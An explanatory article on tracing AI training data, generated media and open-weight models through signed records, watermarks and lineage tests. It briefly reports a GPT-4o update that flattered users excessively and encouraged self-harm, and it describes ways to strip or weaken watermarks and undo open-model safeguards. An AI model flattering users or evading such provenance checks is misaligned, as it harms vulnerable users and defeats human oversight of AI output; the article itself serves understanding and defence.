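# Tracing AI after release: the origin of training data, images and open models

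## What can be traced once an AI system is released?

The provenance of a file, dataset or AI model is where it came from and what people have done to it since. For AI systems, provenance covers the data used to train a model, the text, pictures and video it produces, and the model itself. Developers now publish many models for anyone to download and change.

A novelist might want to trace training data because she suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her books. The company hasn't published a list of its sources, so she can only type questions into the chatbot. For generated content, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a newsroom that receives a recompressed video after it has passed through several accounts and platforms. A camera may have captured part of the scene, a model may have generated another part, and someone may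 have replaced the soundtrack. The editors want to know which parts are synthetic and where this version came from.

For models, the question is which earlier model a given one was built from. The American chip company NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron family of language models. According to its documentation, some began as Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, others as Llama models from Meta, and the rest as NVIDIA's own. A buyer with rules about foreign technology might ask whether a particular Nemotron model descends from Qwen, and whether anyone could tell without the documentation. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined this case with two tools for comparing models, one made by Cisco and the other by VAIL, the company where they work.

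### How models are made, released and remade

A modern AI model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers arrive at these numbers. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. During pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. In fine-tuning, they train this model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiological images, to improve it at a particular job.

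The developer can keep the finished weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or a programming interface (API), or it can publish them, which makes the model an open-weight model. Bengio and colleagues note that most developers who release weights withhold the training data and training code, so the novelist's question can remain unanswered even for a model she could run at home.

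Anyone who holds a model's weights can use them to make a new model, called a derivative, by fine-tuning or several other methods. Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Merging combines two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging the weights in the same position. A merged model therefore has at least two parents, and its lineage, the chain of derivations behind it, branches like a family tree. Distillation instead trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", so the student can pick up the teacher's abilities without containing any of its weights.

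Publishing a model's weights also ends most of the developer's control over it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Users can switch off any filter that ships alongside such a model, and with enough fine-tuning they can undo the safeguards inside it. No central server records what they do with it. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real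 obstacle for casual users, but existing copies stay in circulation.

### Four kinds of evidence

Someone who wants to trace a file or a model can draw on declared records, planted marks, natural traces and statistical tests on behaviour.

A declared record is a deliberate statement of origin, such as the metadata in a photograph or a model card, the description that developers publish with a model. Ordinary metadata is easy to edit. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a stronger version called Content Credentials, which follows the open C2PA standard. Software attaches a manifest of the file's origin and edits and signs it cryptographically, so that later tampering breaks the signature. A valid signature shows who vouched for the record, but it does not make the content true, and the reader has to decide whether to trust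 the signer. Records also get lost, as licence terms do when people copy and modify models.

Planted marks are hidden signals that someone inserts to find later. A watermark in an image is a slight change to the pixels that a matching detector can find. Developers can also mark a model by training it to give an odd answer to a secret prompt or by adding a noise pattern to its weights. A data owner can plant a canary, a random and unique string, in their own documents and later check whether a model has memorised it. All of these marks must be added before the file is released. Checking for a mark may also require its owner's help, because owners may keep the detector private so that attackers can't practise on it. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards before any company makes a detector public. They also expected laws taking effect in 2026 to require wide use of signed records and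 marks.

Natural traces need no preparation. Image generators leave regularities in their output, for instance from the step that enlarges a small internal picture to full size. *SPRINT* (2025) uses the term passive fingerprints for methods that read such artefacts without changing the generator or adding a signal. For models, the corresponding trace is the numerical similarity between a derivative's weights and its parent's. However, it can be unclear what a natural trace indicates. Jia and colleagues observe that early image detectors often recognised one production process rather than synthetic origin in general.

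A statistical test on behaviour compares a model's responses with those expected if it had no link to the suspected source. In membership inference, the tester checks whether a model predicts a given text better than similar texts that cannot have been in its training data. To test whether one model descends from another, the tester can give both the same inputs and measure how similar their responses are.

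Content fingerprints are stored digests of known files, so they can only match a file that somebody has registered. They belong with the declared records, although their name makes them easy to confuse with the traces just described. Young and colleagues judge them too weak for high-confidence verification but useful in manual investigations.

How much can be traced depends on access. The person checking may have only an output, may be able to query the model (black-box access), or may have its weights (white-box access).

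| Evidence | Generated content | Training data | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared records | Content Credentials; needs the file | Published list of sources; needs the document | Model card; needs the page |
| Planted marks | Watermark; needs the file and a detector | Canary; needs queries | Secret prompt; needs queries. Pattern in the weights; needs the weights |
| Natural traces | Generator artefacts; needs the file | Copied passages; needs the output | Similar weights; needs both sets of weights |
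| Tests on behaviour | Whether a suspected generator can reproduce the image; needs queries or weights | Membership inference; needs queries, often with the model's probabilities | Similar responses; needs queries to both models |

Querying a model can involve more than exchanging text with it in a chat window. VAIL's tool feeds fixed inputs to a model and reads its logits, the raw scores the model assigns to every possible next word or word fragment. Anyone can get these scores from an open-weight model. When a developer releases a model's weights, it loses control of the model, but outside investigators get more to work with than they would have on a closed system.

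A signal can also be lost over time as a file is handled. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that it remains recoverable after the cropping, recompression and reposting that the file is likely to go through, given that it was recoverable before. If a watermark detector finds the mark in 95% of fresh images and the mark's durability is 0.9, the detector will find it in only about 86% of images that have gone through such handling.

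### Error rates and what an accusation is worth

Tests of provenance make two kinds of error. A detector of generated images, for example, can miss a generated image or flag a real one. Its true positive rate is the share of generated images it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of real images it flags. The probability that a flagged image is generated depends on both rates and on the share of tested images that are generated.

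On a platform with one million images, of which 2%, or 20,000, are AI-generated, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% would flag 19,000 of the generated images and miss 1,000. With a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 9,800 of the 980,000 real images, so about 34% of the 28,800 flagged images would be real. If the false positive rate were 0.1% and the true positive rate stayed the same, the detector would flag 980 real images, about 5% of all flagged images. This would require a better detector, because setting a stricter threshold on the first one would reduce false alarms but would normally miss more generated images.

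The general formula, with *p* for the share of generated items, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

share of flags that are correct = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to student essays. If 1% of essays are machine-written, a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% is right about only about 16% of the essays it flags. If half are machine-written, the same detector is right about 95% of those it flags. The share of generated content can also affect which detector is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares image detectors. In a stream with 1% generated images, one detector's flags would be right 57% of the time. The flags of an ensemble, which combines the results of several detectors, would be right only 13% of the time because its false positive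 rate was more than nine times as high. Jia and colleagues conclude that a detector score can be good enough to decide what a person should look at next and still be far too weak to support a public accusation.

Tests of model descent and of training data usually report a p-value instead of a yes-or-no answer. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no link, an assumption called the null hypothesis. For each of 46 Nemotron models, for example, Chang and colleagues counted the Qwen models among the 100 most similar models in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159. Qwen models made up an average of 28.1% of these for Nemotron models with documented Qwen ancestry, 20.4% for those built on NVIDIA's own weights and 3.9% for those built on Llama.

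The null hypothesis is that ancestry has nothing to do with these shares. To test it, the researchers shuffled the ancestry labels among the 46 models 100,000 times and counted the shuffles, *r*, that produced the expected ordering at least as strongly as the real labels did. The p-value is (*r* + 1)/100,001. They report 0.00002, which means that one shuffle matched or exceeded the result from the real labels. With Cisco's tool, which compares weights, the p-value was 0.00001, which means that no shuffle did.

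Results like these are probably not due to chance, but they can have causes other than descent. The models built on NVIDIA's own weights also had a higher share of Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average of 14.9%, although no one has documented Qwen weights in them. Chang and colleagues point out that models can become similar through shared designs, data or teachers, and NVIDIA has said that it used Qwen models to produce synthetic training data. Chang and colleagues treat similarity as a reason to investigate, or as support for a lineage that has other evidence, but not as proof.

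The chance that two matched models are related also depends on the base rate, which here is the share of compared pairs that are related. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean a 99% chance that they are related, just as a 1% false positive rate did not make 99% of the flags correct. Casper and colleagues estimate that charting all the models on a platform like Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons with current methods. At a threshold of 0.01, one million comparisons between unrelated models would yield around 10,000 false matches.

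### Provenance as a safeguard for open-weight models

In a March 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Casper and colleagues place model provenance last among five groups of technical safeguards for open-weight models. The other four are filtering harmful material out of the training data, training models to resist tampering, testing what they can do after tampering, and releasing them in stages. Provenance is meant to show what happens after release, for example by identifying a model and how people have modified it since publication, but it does not stop anyone from misusing the model.

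Methods for tracing released models fall into model watermarks, heritage inference (working out descent from the models themselves) and proof of training, in which a developer proves cryptographically that it followed a stated process, such as leaving out a certain kind of data. All three have large gaps. Common modifications such as quantization and merging can make watermarks undetectable. Heritage inference has concentrated on models with one parent and still largely cannot trace merged models. Proofs of training require too much computation for models of current size.

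*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research priorities by an international group of AI researchers, takes a more hopeful view of the same weaknesses. It compares tracing methods for AI-generated content to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, which is useful even though people can evade it. It says the largest obstacle is standardising these methods and getting applications to adopt them.

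Adoption appears even lower for models. Casper and colleagues searched technical reports and model cards for any mention of the five groups of safeguards. They covered ten widely downloaded families of language models released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma3 and gpt-oss, and six image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. Six of the ten language-model reports mentioned filtering data for safety, and OpenAI devoted a separate paper to tampering tests on gpt-oss. None of the sixteen mentioned model provenance techniques.

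Casper and colleagues note that "no mention" does not imply "not implemented". A developer might well keep quiet about a secret mark in its weights. The possible reasons they give for developers not mentioning these techniques are that developers do not use them, use them without saying so, or have no effective ones to use. They chose the language models from download figures of October 2025, so the count excludes later releases. They also did not examine data provenance, so the study does not show whether any of the image generators watermark their pictures.

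## Can a file carry a trustworthy record of where it came from?

Content Credentials are the technology industry's main attempt to give files a record of origin that is hard to forge. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing them in 2021. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which oversees the standard, lists hundreds of members, among them chipmakers, camera manufacturers, news organisations and AI developers. Membership and use are voluntary.

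### What the record contains

The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, builds a manifest out of assertions, which are statements about the file, such as which camera took the picture, what an editing program did to it, or that an AI model produced it. At least one assertion in an ordinary manifest must contain a cryptographic hash of the file, which C2PA calls a hard binding. The hash is a short string of digits computed from the file's data. Changing a single pixel produces a different string, and nobody can in practice construct another file with the same one. The camera or program that writes the manifest computes the hash over the whole file except the space the manifest will occupy.

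The camera or program then writes a claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. This one signature protects the whole record. If a forger alters a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hard binding. If the forger rewrites the hard binding to fit the altered picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger then corrects the claim, the signature fails.

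The signer doesn't vouch for everything in the manifest. The claim separates "created" assertions, which the standard attributes to the signer, from "gathered" ones, which came from elsewhere, such as text a person typed in. The hard binding may cover ordinary metadata, such as a GPS position stored in the photograph, so any change to it can be detected. But the signer vouches for that position only if it also appears among the created assertions.

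### Who stands behind the signature

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the manifest includes a certificate in which a certificate authority states whose key it is. C2PA (2025) favored existing standards, so its certificates use X.509, the format also used for secure connections to websites. A verifier traces the certificate back to the authority that issued it and checks that the authority is on a trust list. The signer is normally hardware or software, such as a camera model or an editing program. The core standard doesn't include the photographer's identity, although extensions allow people to add it.

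A manifest is valid, roughly, if it is intact, but it is trusted only if its signer's certificate leads back to a listed authority. The result can therefore depend on which list the software uses. C2PA ran an interim list for early adopters until the end of 2025, froze it on 1 January 2026 and is gradually replacing it with an official one, linked to a conformance programme that sets security requirements for products and certificate authorities. According to *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, which runs the standard's open-source community, the public Verify website still used the interim list after the freeze. The specification also recommends that verification software let users add their own authorities.

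Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when its signing certificate expires or the issuer revokes it early. To keep old photographs verifiable, the signing software can send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the date. The manifest then stays valid if the time-stamp shows that the certificate was valid when the software used it.

### One photograph from camera to platform

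Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard. The camera creates a manifest containing details about itself, a thumbnail and a hash of the picture, then signs the manifest and embeds it in the JPEG. A newspaper that receives the file can conclude that a device with a certificate from a listed authority signed the manifest, and that the parts covered by the hash have not changed since. If the manifest has a trusted time-stamp, the newspaper also knows that the signature existed by that date.

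The photojournalist then crops the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The cropped file has a different hash, so it needs a new manifest. The program treats the original as an "ingredient". It checks the camera's signature and hash, records the result, and copies the camera's manifest into the new file. It then adds an assertion about the crop and signs the new claim with its own key.

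Whoever receives the cropped file can still check the camera's signature. They can't recompute the camera's hash, because the uncropped picture isn't in the file, so they have to rely on the editing program's record that the original passed its checks, as C2PA explains in its guide to the standard. At this stage, the evidence that the picture came from the camera is only as reliable as the editing program. If she had made the crop in a program that ignores the standard and then reopened the picture in one that supports it, the second program's signature would implicitly attest to a crop that no assertion describes.

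Finally, she posts the picture to a social platform. Platforms often re-encode uploads at a different size or quality, and a hard binding won't match the re-encoded copy, however similar it looks. The platform could write a new manifest that lists the upload as its ingredient, so a reader could trace the picture back through the platform and the editing program to the camera. If the platform discards the manifest, the reader has only the picture and whatever label the platform chooses to display.

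### A valid signature on a false picture

A camera can produce a valid signature for a photograph of a staged accident or of a screen showing a generated image. In September 2025 a photographer showed that a camera could also sign a picture it had not taken.

Nikon had just introduced its Authenticity Service with a firmware update for the Z6III camera, mainly for media organisations and others who need highly trustworthy pictures. Adam Horshack, a Z6III owner, found that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots in one image, could merge an unsigned photograph with a signed one and authenticate the result. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported that Nikon suspended the service on 5 September.

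Horshack then generated a picture of a pug flying a plane and encoded it in Nikon's raw format. He grafted the data onto a file from a second Z6III that had no signing certificate, and ran the result through the first camera's multiple-exposure mode. The signed image was an exact digital copy of the generated one, and it passed validation. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), suspending the service had only stopped new users from installing certificates. Horshack argued on Nikon Rumors that Nikon would probably have to revoke the existing certificates, because images signed through the fault would otherwise still pass validation after a repair. Nikon confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

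Horshack got a certified Nikon camera to sign content that its own sensor had not recorded, without breaking the cryptography or stealing a key. The signature was correct evidence that the camera had signed the file. Trusting the content also required assuming that the camera would sign only what its sensor had recorded, which no verifier can check from the file. Young and colleagues suggest strengthening cameras and other devices with secure enclaves, isolated areas of a chip that protect sensitive operations. An enclave that guarded only the signing key would not have stopped Horshack, because he got the camera to use the key for him.

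Revoking a certificate can also invalidate genuine pictures along with forged ones. C2PA lets an authority revoke some of a certificate's signatures and keep others, based on their time-stamps. This works well when a thief steals a key on a known date, because earlier photographs can stay valid. But Nikon's fault was already present in the firmware that introduced the service, so no cut-off date would have separated forged pictures from genuine ones. Revocation also depends on verification software checking for it. Under the specification, software may skip the online check of a certificate's status, which produces a notice rather than a failure.

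### Do platforms keep and show the record?

The Washington Post generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file had Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the method. Its reporters posted the clip to eight major social platforms using the default settings, and all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube indicated that the video might not be real, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to open. The test used only one clip, so it can't establish how often platforms remove credentials.

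In a larger test of visible labels, the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. It reported in October 2025 that the platforms had correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

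In March 2026 Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools:

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about one third |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Meta, which owns Instagram, had announced in 2024 that it would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated images.

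The Post tested whether the record survived for others to inspect, while Indicator looked for a label. A platform can read a manifest during upload, display a label and then delete the manifest, leaving viewers to trust the platform's label. It can also read the manifest and show nothing. Andy Parsons, who directs content authenticity work at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

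Some labels failed because companies record the same fact in different places. Google had begun to add Content Credentials more consistently by March 2026. Indicator found that Meta did not appear to add them to images from its meta.ai website, although it sits on the coalition's steering committee. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traced part of the problem to Meta's use of an older metadata field. Instagram recognised some of the meta.ai images as AI-generated, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest detected OpenAI's declaration of AI origin but missed the one from Google's Gemini, even though both companies put it inside a C2PA manifest.

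### When the record is missing

A generated file can lose its record before it reaches any platform. When The Decoder saved the same Sora video in two ways, the download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them. The Post found that the version of Sora for software developers added no credentials. Genuine photographs often lack them too, because many cameras and programs don't support the standard.

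How much a missing record should change someone's mind depends on how often generated and real pictures lack one:

odds of generated after the check = odds before × (share of generated pictures without a record / share of real pictures without a record)

Suppose that 20% of the pictures on a platform are generated, and that 90% of the generated pictures and 99% of the real ones have no record. A missing record then lowers the odds that a picture is generated from 0.25 to about 0.23, which is a drop in probability from 20% to 18.5%. On a platform that strips the records from every upload, both shares are 100%, so a missing record is no evidence either way. It would be strong evidence only if nearly all pictures of one kind kept their records.

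C2PA addresses stripping by storing a second copy of the manifest in a searchable repository and using a "soft binding" to link the picture to it. One type of soft binding is an invisible watermark containing an identifier. Someone who finds a bare copy of the picture runs a detector, reads the identifier and retrieves the manifest. The other type is a content fingerprint, which the signer computes from the picture's visible content and stores in the repository. The finder computes the fingerprint of the bare copy and searches for a close match. Both methods require someone to have stored the manifest.

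A recovered manifest is weaker evidence than one that arrives in an intact file. Its signature can still be valid, but if a platform has re-encoded the picture, the hard binding no longer matches. Whoever recovers it then knows that a signed record exists for a very similar picture and has to work out what has changed. A fingerprint that still matches after recompression might also match after a small edit that changes the meaning, such as a different number on a street sign. The specification therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one.

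A watermark detector reads an identifier from the picture, so it doesn't have to search for a near match. Recovering the right manifest then depends on the watermark surviving the handling that removed the manifest, and on nobody having copied the watermark onto a different picture.

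## Can a hidden watermark show which system made a picture or a text?

A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive the re-encoding that separates a picture from its signed record. In 2023 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced the SynthID family of watermarks, which now has versions for images, video, audio and text. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the image version, which Google was by then adding to every picture its models generated.

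### How SynthID marks a picture

SynthID-Image has two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly changed pixels. The decoder takes any picture and returns a score, which should be high if the picture carries the mark. The decoder doesn't need the original picture or the prompt that produced it.

The developers train the two networks together. The encoder marks a training picture, and software alters the marked and unmarked versions as an ordinary user might, for instance by cropping or compressing them. The decoder then classifies each version. An algorithm adjusts both networks to solve this problem:

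minimise (errors on altered marked pictures + errors on altered unmarked pictures), subject to: visible difference between original and marked copy ≤ ε

The limit ε sets how much the encoder may change a picture. A higher limit allows a stronger mark, which survives more handling but is easier to see. Storing a message, called a payload, in the mark makes this compromise harder because the same small changes have to carry more information. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white pictures are difficult to mark invisibly. Gowal and colleagues suggest leaving nearly uniform images unmarked, so a negative result on a very plain picture means less than one on a detailed photograph.

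To turn the decoder's score into an answer, the operator compares it with the scores of a calibration set, a collection of pictures whose status the operator already knows. If the set contains *n* unmarked pictures and *k* of them score at least as high as the picture in question, the p-value is:

p = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose 4 of 9,999 unmarked pictures score that high. The p-value is then 0.0005. An operator who accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% sets the threshold at 0.001, so this picture counts as marked.

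The operator can run the same calculation on the marked pictures in the set, counting those that score at least as low. The detector can confidently report that a picture has no watermark only if its score would be unusually low for a marked picture. A badly compressed picture may get a score that is plausible for both marked and unmarked pictures, and the detector can then abstain. If the operator demands lower rates of both false positives and false negatives, more pictures fall into this middle range. The error rates also depend on how closely the calibration pictures resemble those that people later submit. Gowal and colleagues therefore recommend updating the set when necessary and including altered copies in it.

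### How visible and how durable the mark is

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies, against seven other watermarking models, including some from Adobe, Microsoft and Meta. To measure picture quality, they generated 1,000 pictures with Google's Imagen and collected 10,000 human ratings for each watermark, half on marked pictures and half on unmarked ones. The raters saw one version at a time and looked for flaws. SynthID-O increased the rate of reported flaws the least, and an older model called StegaStamp increased it the most. Automatic quality measures were a poor substitute for the raters because they missed small but obvious flaws.

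To test robustness, the researchers applied 30 everyday alterations, such as rotation, compression, colour filters and added text, to 10,000 photographs. They set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%, averaged over the strongest alterations. The table gives the approximate share of marked pictures that three of the detectors missed. Meta's WAM was the closest competitor overall.

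| Alteration | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types, random strength | 0.02% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| All types, greatest strength | 0.28% | 16.6% | 33% |
| Noise, greatest strength | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Rotation, cropping and similar, greatest strength | 0.03% | 24% | 84% |
| Several alterations combined, greatest strength | 1.9% | 44% | 73% |

StegaStamp never failed under noise, but its mark was the most visible. SynthID-O missed few pictures in any category and changed them less noticeably. However, Google's own researchers ran the comparison, and outsiders can't easily repeat it because SynthID-O is available only through partnerships. The test photographs came from ImageNet, a standard research collection, so the miss rates don't show how well the mark holds up on logos, drawings and other pictures that are hard to mark.

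Everyday alterations are also an easier test for a watermark than deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible, so they try to make removal difficult. Theorists have shown that, under plausible assumptions, any watermark can be removed without degrading the content.

### Marking during generation

Some generators add a watermark while making the picture. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture step by step. A developer can use a secret key to choose the starting noise. The detector then runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and checks it against the key.

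This approach can leave the quality of each picture untouched, whereas an encoder that works on the finished picture always changes it a little and takes extra time. But it may reduce the variety of the pictures a model produces, which is very hard to measure. Checking for the watermark also means running the diffusion model backwards, which takes a lot of computation, and Gowal and colleagues expect operators to check pictures far more often than they mark them.

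Google uses a separate encoder mainly because it has many generators and keeps replacing them. A mark made during generation depends on the design of one model, so each new model could require another detector. A separate encoder can mark the output of any model, and the payload can record which model produced it.

### How many bits it takes to name a source

A payload of *C* bits can take 2^*C* values. Ten bits can identify one of 1,024 models or services, and 30 bits one of about a billion accounts. With 38 bits, Google could give a separate number to each of the 180 billion images and videos it says it has marked. The payload is only a number, so someone has to keep the table that links it to a model, company or account.

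SynthID-O can store 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. After the strongest alterations in the test, the decoder read an average of 98.07% of the bits correctly. A single wrong bit can point to the wrong source. If the errors were independent, the decoder would read an entire 30-bit payload correctly about 56% of the time (0.9807^30), but an entire 136-bit payload only about 7% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, so more payloads would be read correctly than these figures suggest, though a longer payload is still more likely to contain an error.

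An encoder can use spare capacity to make a short message more reliable. If it stores a 30-bit number three times, using 90 bits, the decoder can take the majority value for each bit. Again assuming independent errors, the decoder would recover the number about 97% of the time. Gowal and colleagues ran their tests without such error correction.

SynthID detects a watermark and reads its payload separately, so an operator may be confident that a picture is marked without being able to read who marked it. A positive result once pointed to Google, but several companies now use the system, and telling them apart requires a readable payload.

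The mark can also mislead when its payload is readable, because an attacker may forge one to make a genuine picture look generated. To defend against this, Gowal and colleagues train the encoder to produce a mark that fits only the picture it was made for. They also suggest accepting a payload only if the picture matches a stored content fingerprint of a picture the system generated.

### Marking text through the choice of words

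A text watermark can be hidden in the choice of words, because a language model often has several acceptable ones to choose from. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and the software running it uses those probabilities to draw one at random. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed influencing this draw with a secret key. The software uses the key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the favoured ones. The division changes from one position to the next, so the watermark doesn't show up as repeated words or phrases. Anyone with the key can reconstruct each division and count how many of the text's tokens were favoured.

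Suppose the favoured words make up half the vocabulary at each step, and a passage has 100 words. In unmarked text, about 50 of them should be favoured by chance, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the detector counts 70, the result lies four standard deviations above the average:

z = (70 − 50) / 5 = 4

The chance of such a high score in unmarked text is about 3 in 100,000. A 20-word passage with the same proportion, 14 favoured words, is much weaker evidence, because unmarked text would contain 14 or more about 6% of the time.

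Factual text has a similar problem even when it is long. If 60 of the 100 words are names, dates or fixed phrases that allow no choice, about 30 of them will be favoured by chance. If the software still steers 70% of the other 40 words to the favoured side, the total is 58 and z falls to 1.6. Rewriting part of the text also lowers z, because the new words are favoured only half the time. Each replacement can also disturb the test for the words after it, since the detector needs the original preceding words to reconstruct the division. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024) points out that changing every other word can make the original divisions impossible to recover.

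OpenAI has tested how passage length and word replacement affect detection of its own text watermark, textGrain. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that, in answers to psychology questions, the detector found the mark in about 80% of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of passages twice as long, with a false positive rate of 1%. In another test on 400-token passages, replacing 10% of the words with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% reduced it to 17%.

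The threshold is also much looser than in the worked example. A teacher who ran this detector on 200 essays without a watermark would expect about two false alarms.

### Claude's text watermark

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said that its future models would watermark the text they generate to comply with the European Union's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It belongs to a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

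These methods leave the model's probabilities alone and change only the source of the randomness. The software would normally use an arbitrary random number to settle the choice of word. With the watermark, it computes the number from the key and the few words before. In Aaronson's version, each candidate word *i* gets a number *r_i* between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the highest value of:

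*r_i*^(1/*p_i*)

Here *p_i* is the model's probability for that word. Across many contexts, each word still appears as often as its probability implies, but the chosen words tend to have high numbers. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" a probability of 50% each, the chosen word's number averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in unmarked text. If only one word is possible, its number also averages 1/2, so that word adds nothing to the signal.

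Anthropic reports that the watermark did not affect the quality of Claude's writing in its internal tests. It also cites an experiment in which Google DeepMind used the watermark on part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or the conversation. Anthropic's key can't detect text from another company's model, because that company would use a different key and perhaps a different method. A positive result therefore means that Claude was probably involved. If the result is negative, a person or another model may have written the text, or Claude may have written something too short or predictable to mark.

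Claude can also be involved in a text without being its author. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that communications teams could stamp their own press releases with an AI signature by using Claude to clean up, translate or format them. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves nearly all of the writer's words in place, which may leave too few changes to detect. In a translation, though, Claude chooses every word, so a journalist who wrote an article in French and had Claude translate it into English could get the same detection result as someone who asked Claude to write it from scratch.

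Anthropic introduced the mark worldwide because it had no lasting way to restrict it to one region. It has since extended marking to older models, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. For six of these, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the text may not carry the mark reliably if the user changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

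OpenAI took a narrower approach, announcing in October 2026 that it would add textGrain to eligible output from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only in the European Union. Developers who use its API can opt in, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*.

### Why marks fail in open-weight models

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can mark content reliably because they run the software that generates it. SynthID's image encoder is a separate program that processes the finished picture, and a text watermark is usually a step in the software that picks each word. Neither is part of the model's weights, so someone who downloads an open-weight model chooses their own software and can omit the marking step.

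Developers can try to put the mark into the weights instead. They might fine-tune a language model on marked text until it produces the same statistical pattern, or build small secret adjustments into the scores it gives to particular words. The mark then no longer depends on the user's software, but users who change the weights for other reasons can erase it without knowing it existed. Fine-tuning on unmarked examples can overwrite the pattern, merging can dilute it, and quantization can round off the small differences that carry it.

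Identification would be especially useful for synthetic child sexual abuse material, but Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing it. A watermark used by the large commercial services wouldn't help investigators trace pictures made with those models.

Most of the practical progress in 2025 and 2026 has been on marks for services that the developer controls. SynthID-O improved on earlier image marks partly through training on a much wider range of alterations. TextGrain lets developers choose how much of the unpredictability in a model's word choices to use for the mark. Using more strengthens the signal but leaves less variation in the text. Neither advance prevents the user of an open model from skipping the marking step, and Gowal and colleagues list stronger security for open models among the problems still to solve.

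### How widely companies use SynthID

Gowal and colleagues reported in 2025 that Google had watermarked over ten billion images and video frames. By May 2026, it had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). In October 2026, The Free Press Journal's *Google Opens SynthID Detector To All* reported totals of over 180 billion images and videos and 240,000 years of audio.

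The first figure counts individual video frames and the later ones count whole videos, so the growth between them is not simply tenfold. All three figures come from Google and measure how much content the company has marked, not how many of those marks are still readable in the copies people see online.

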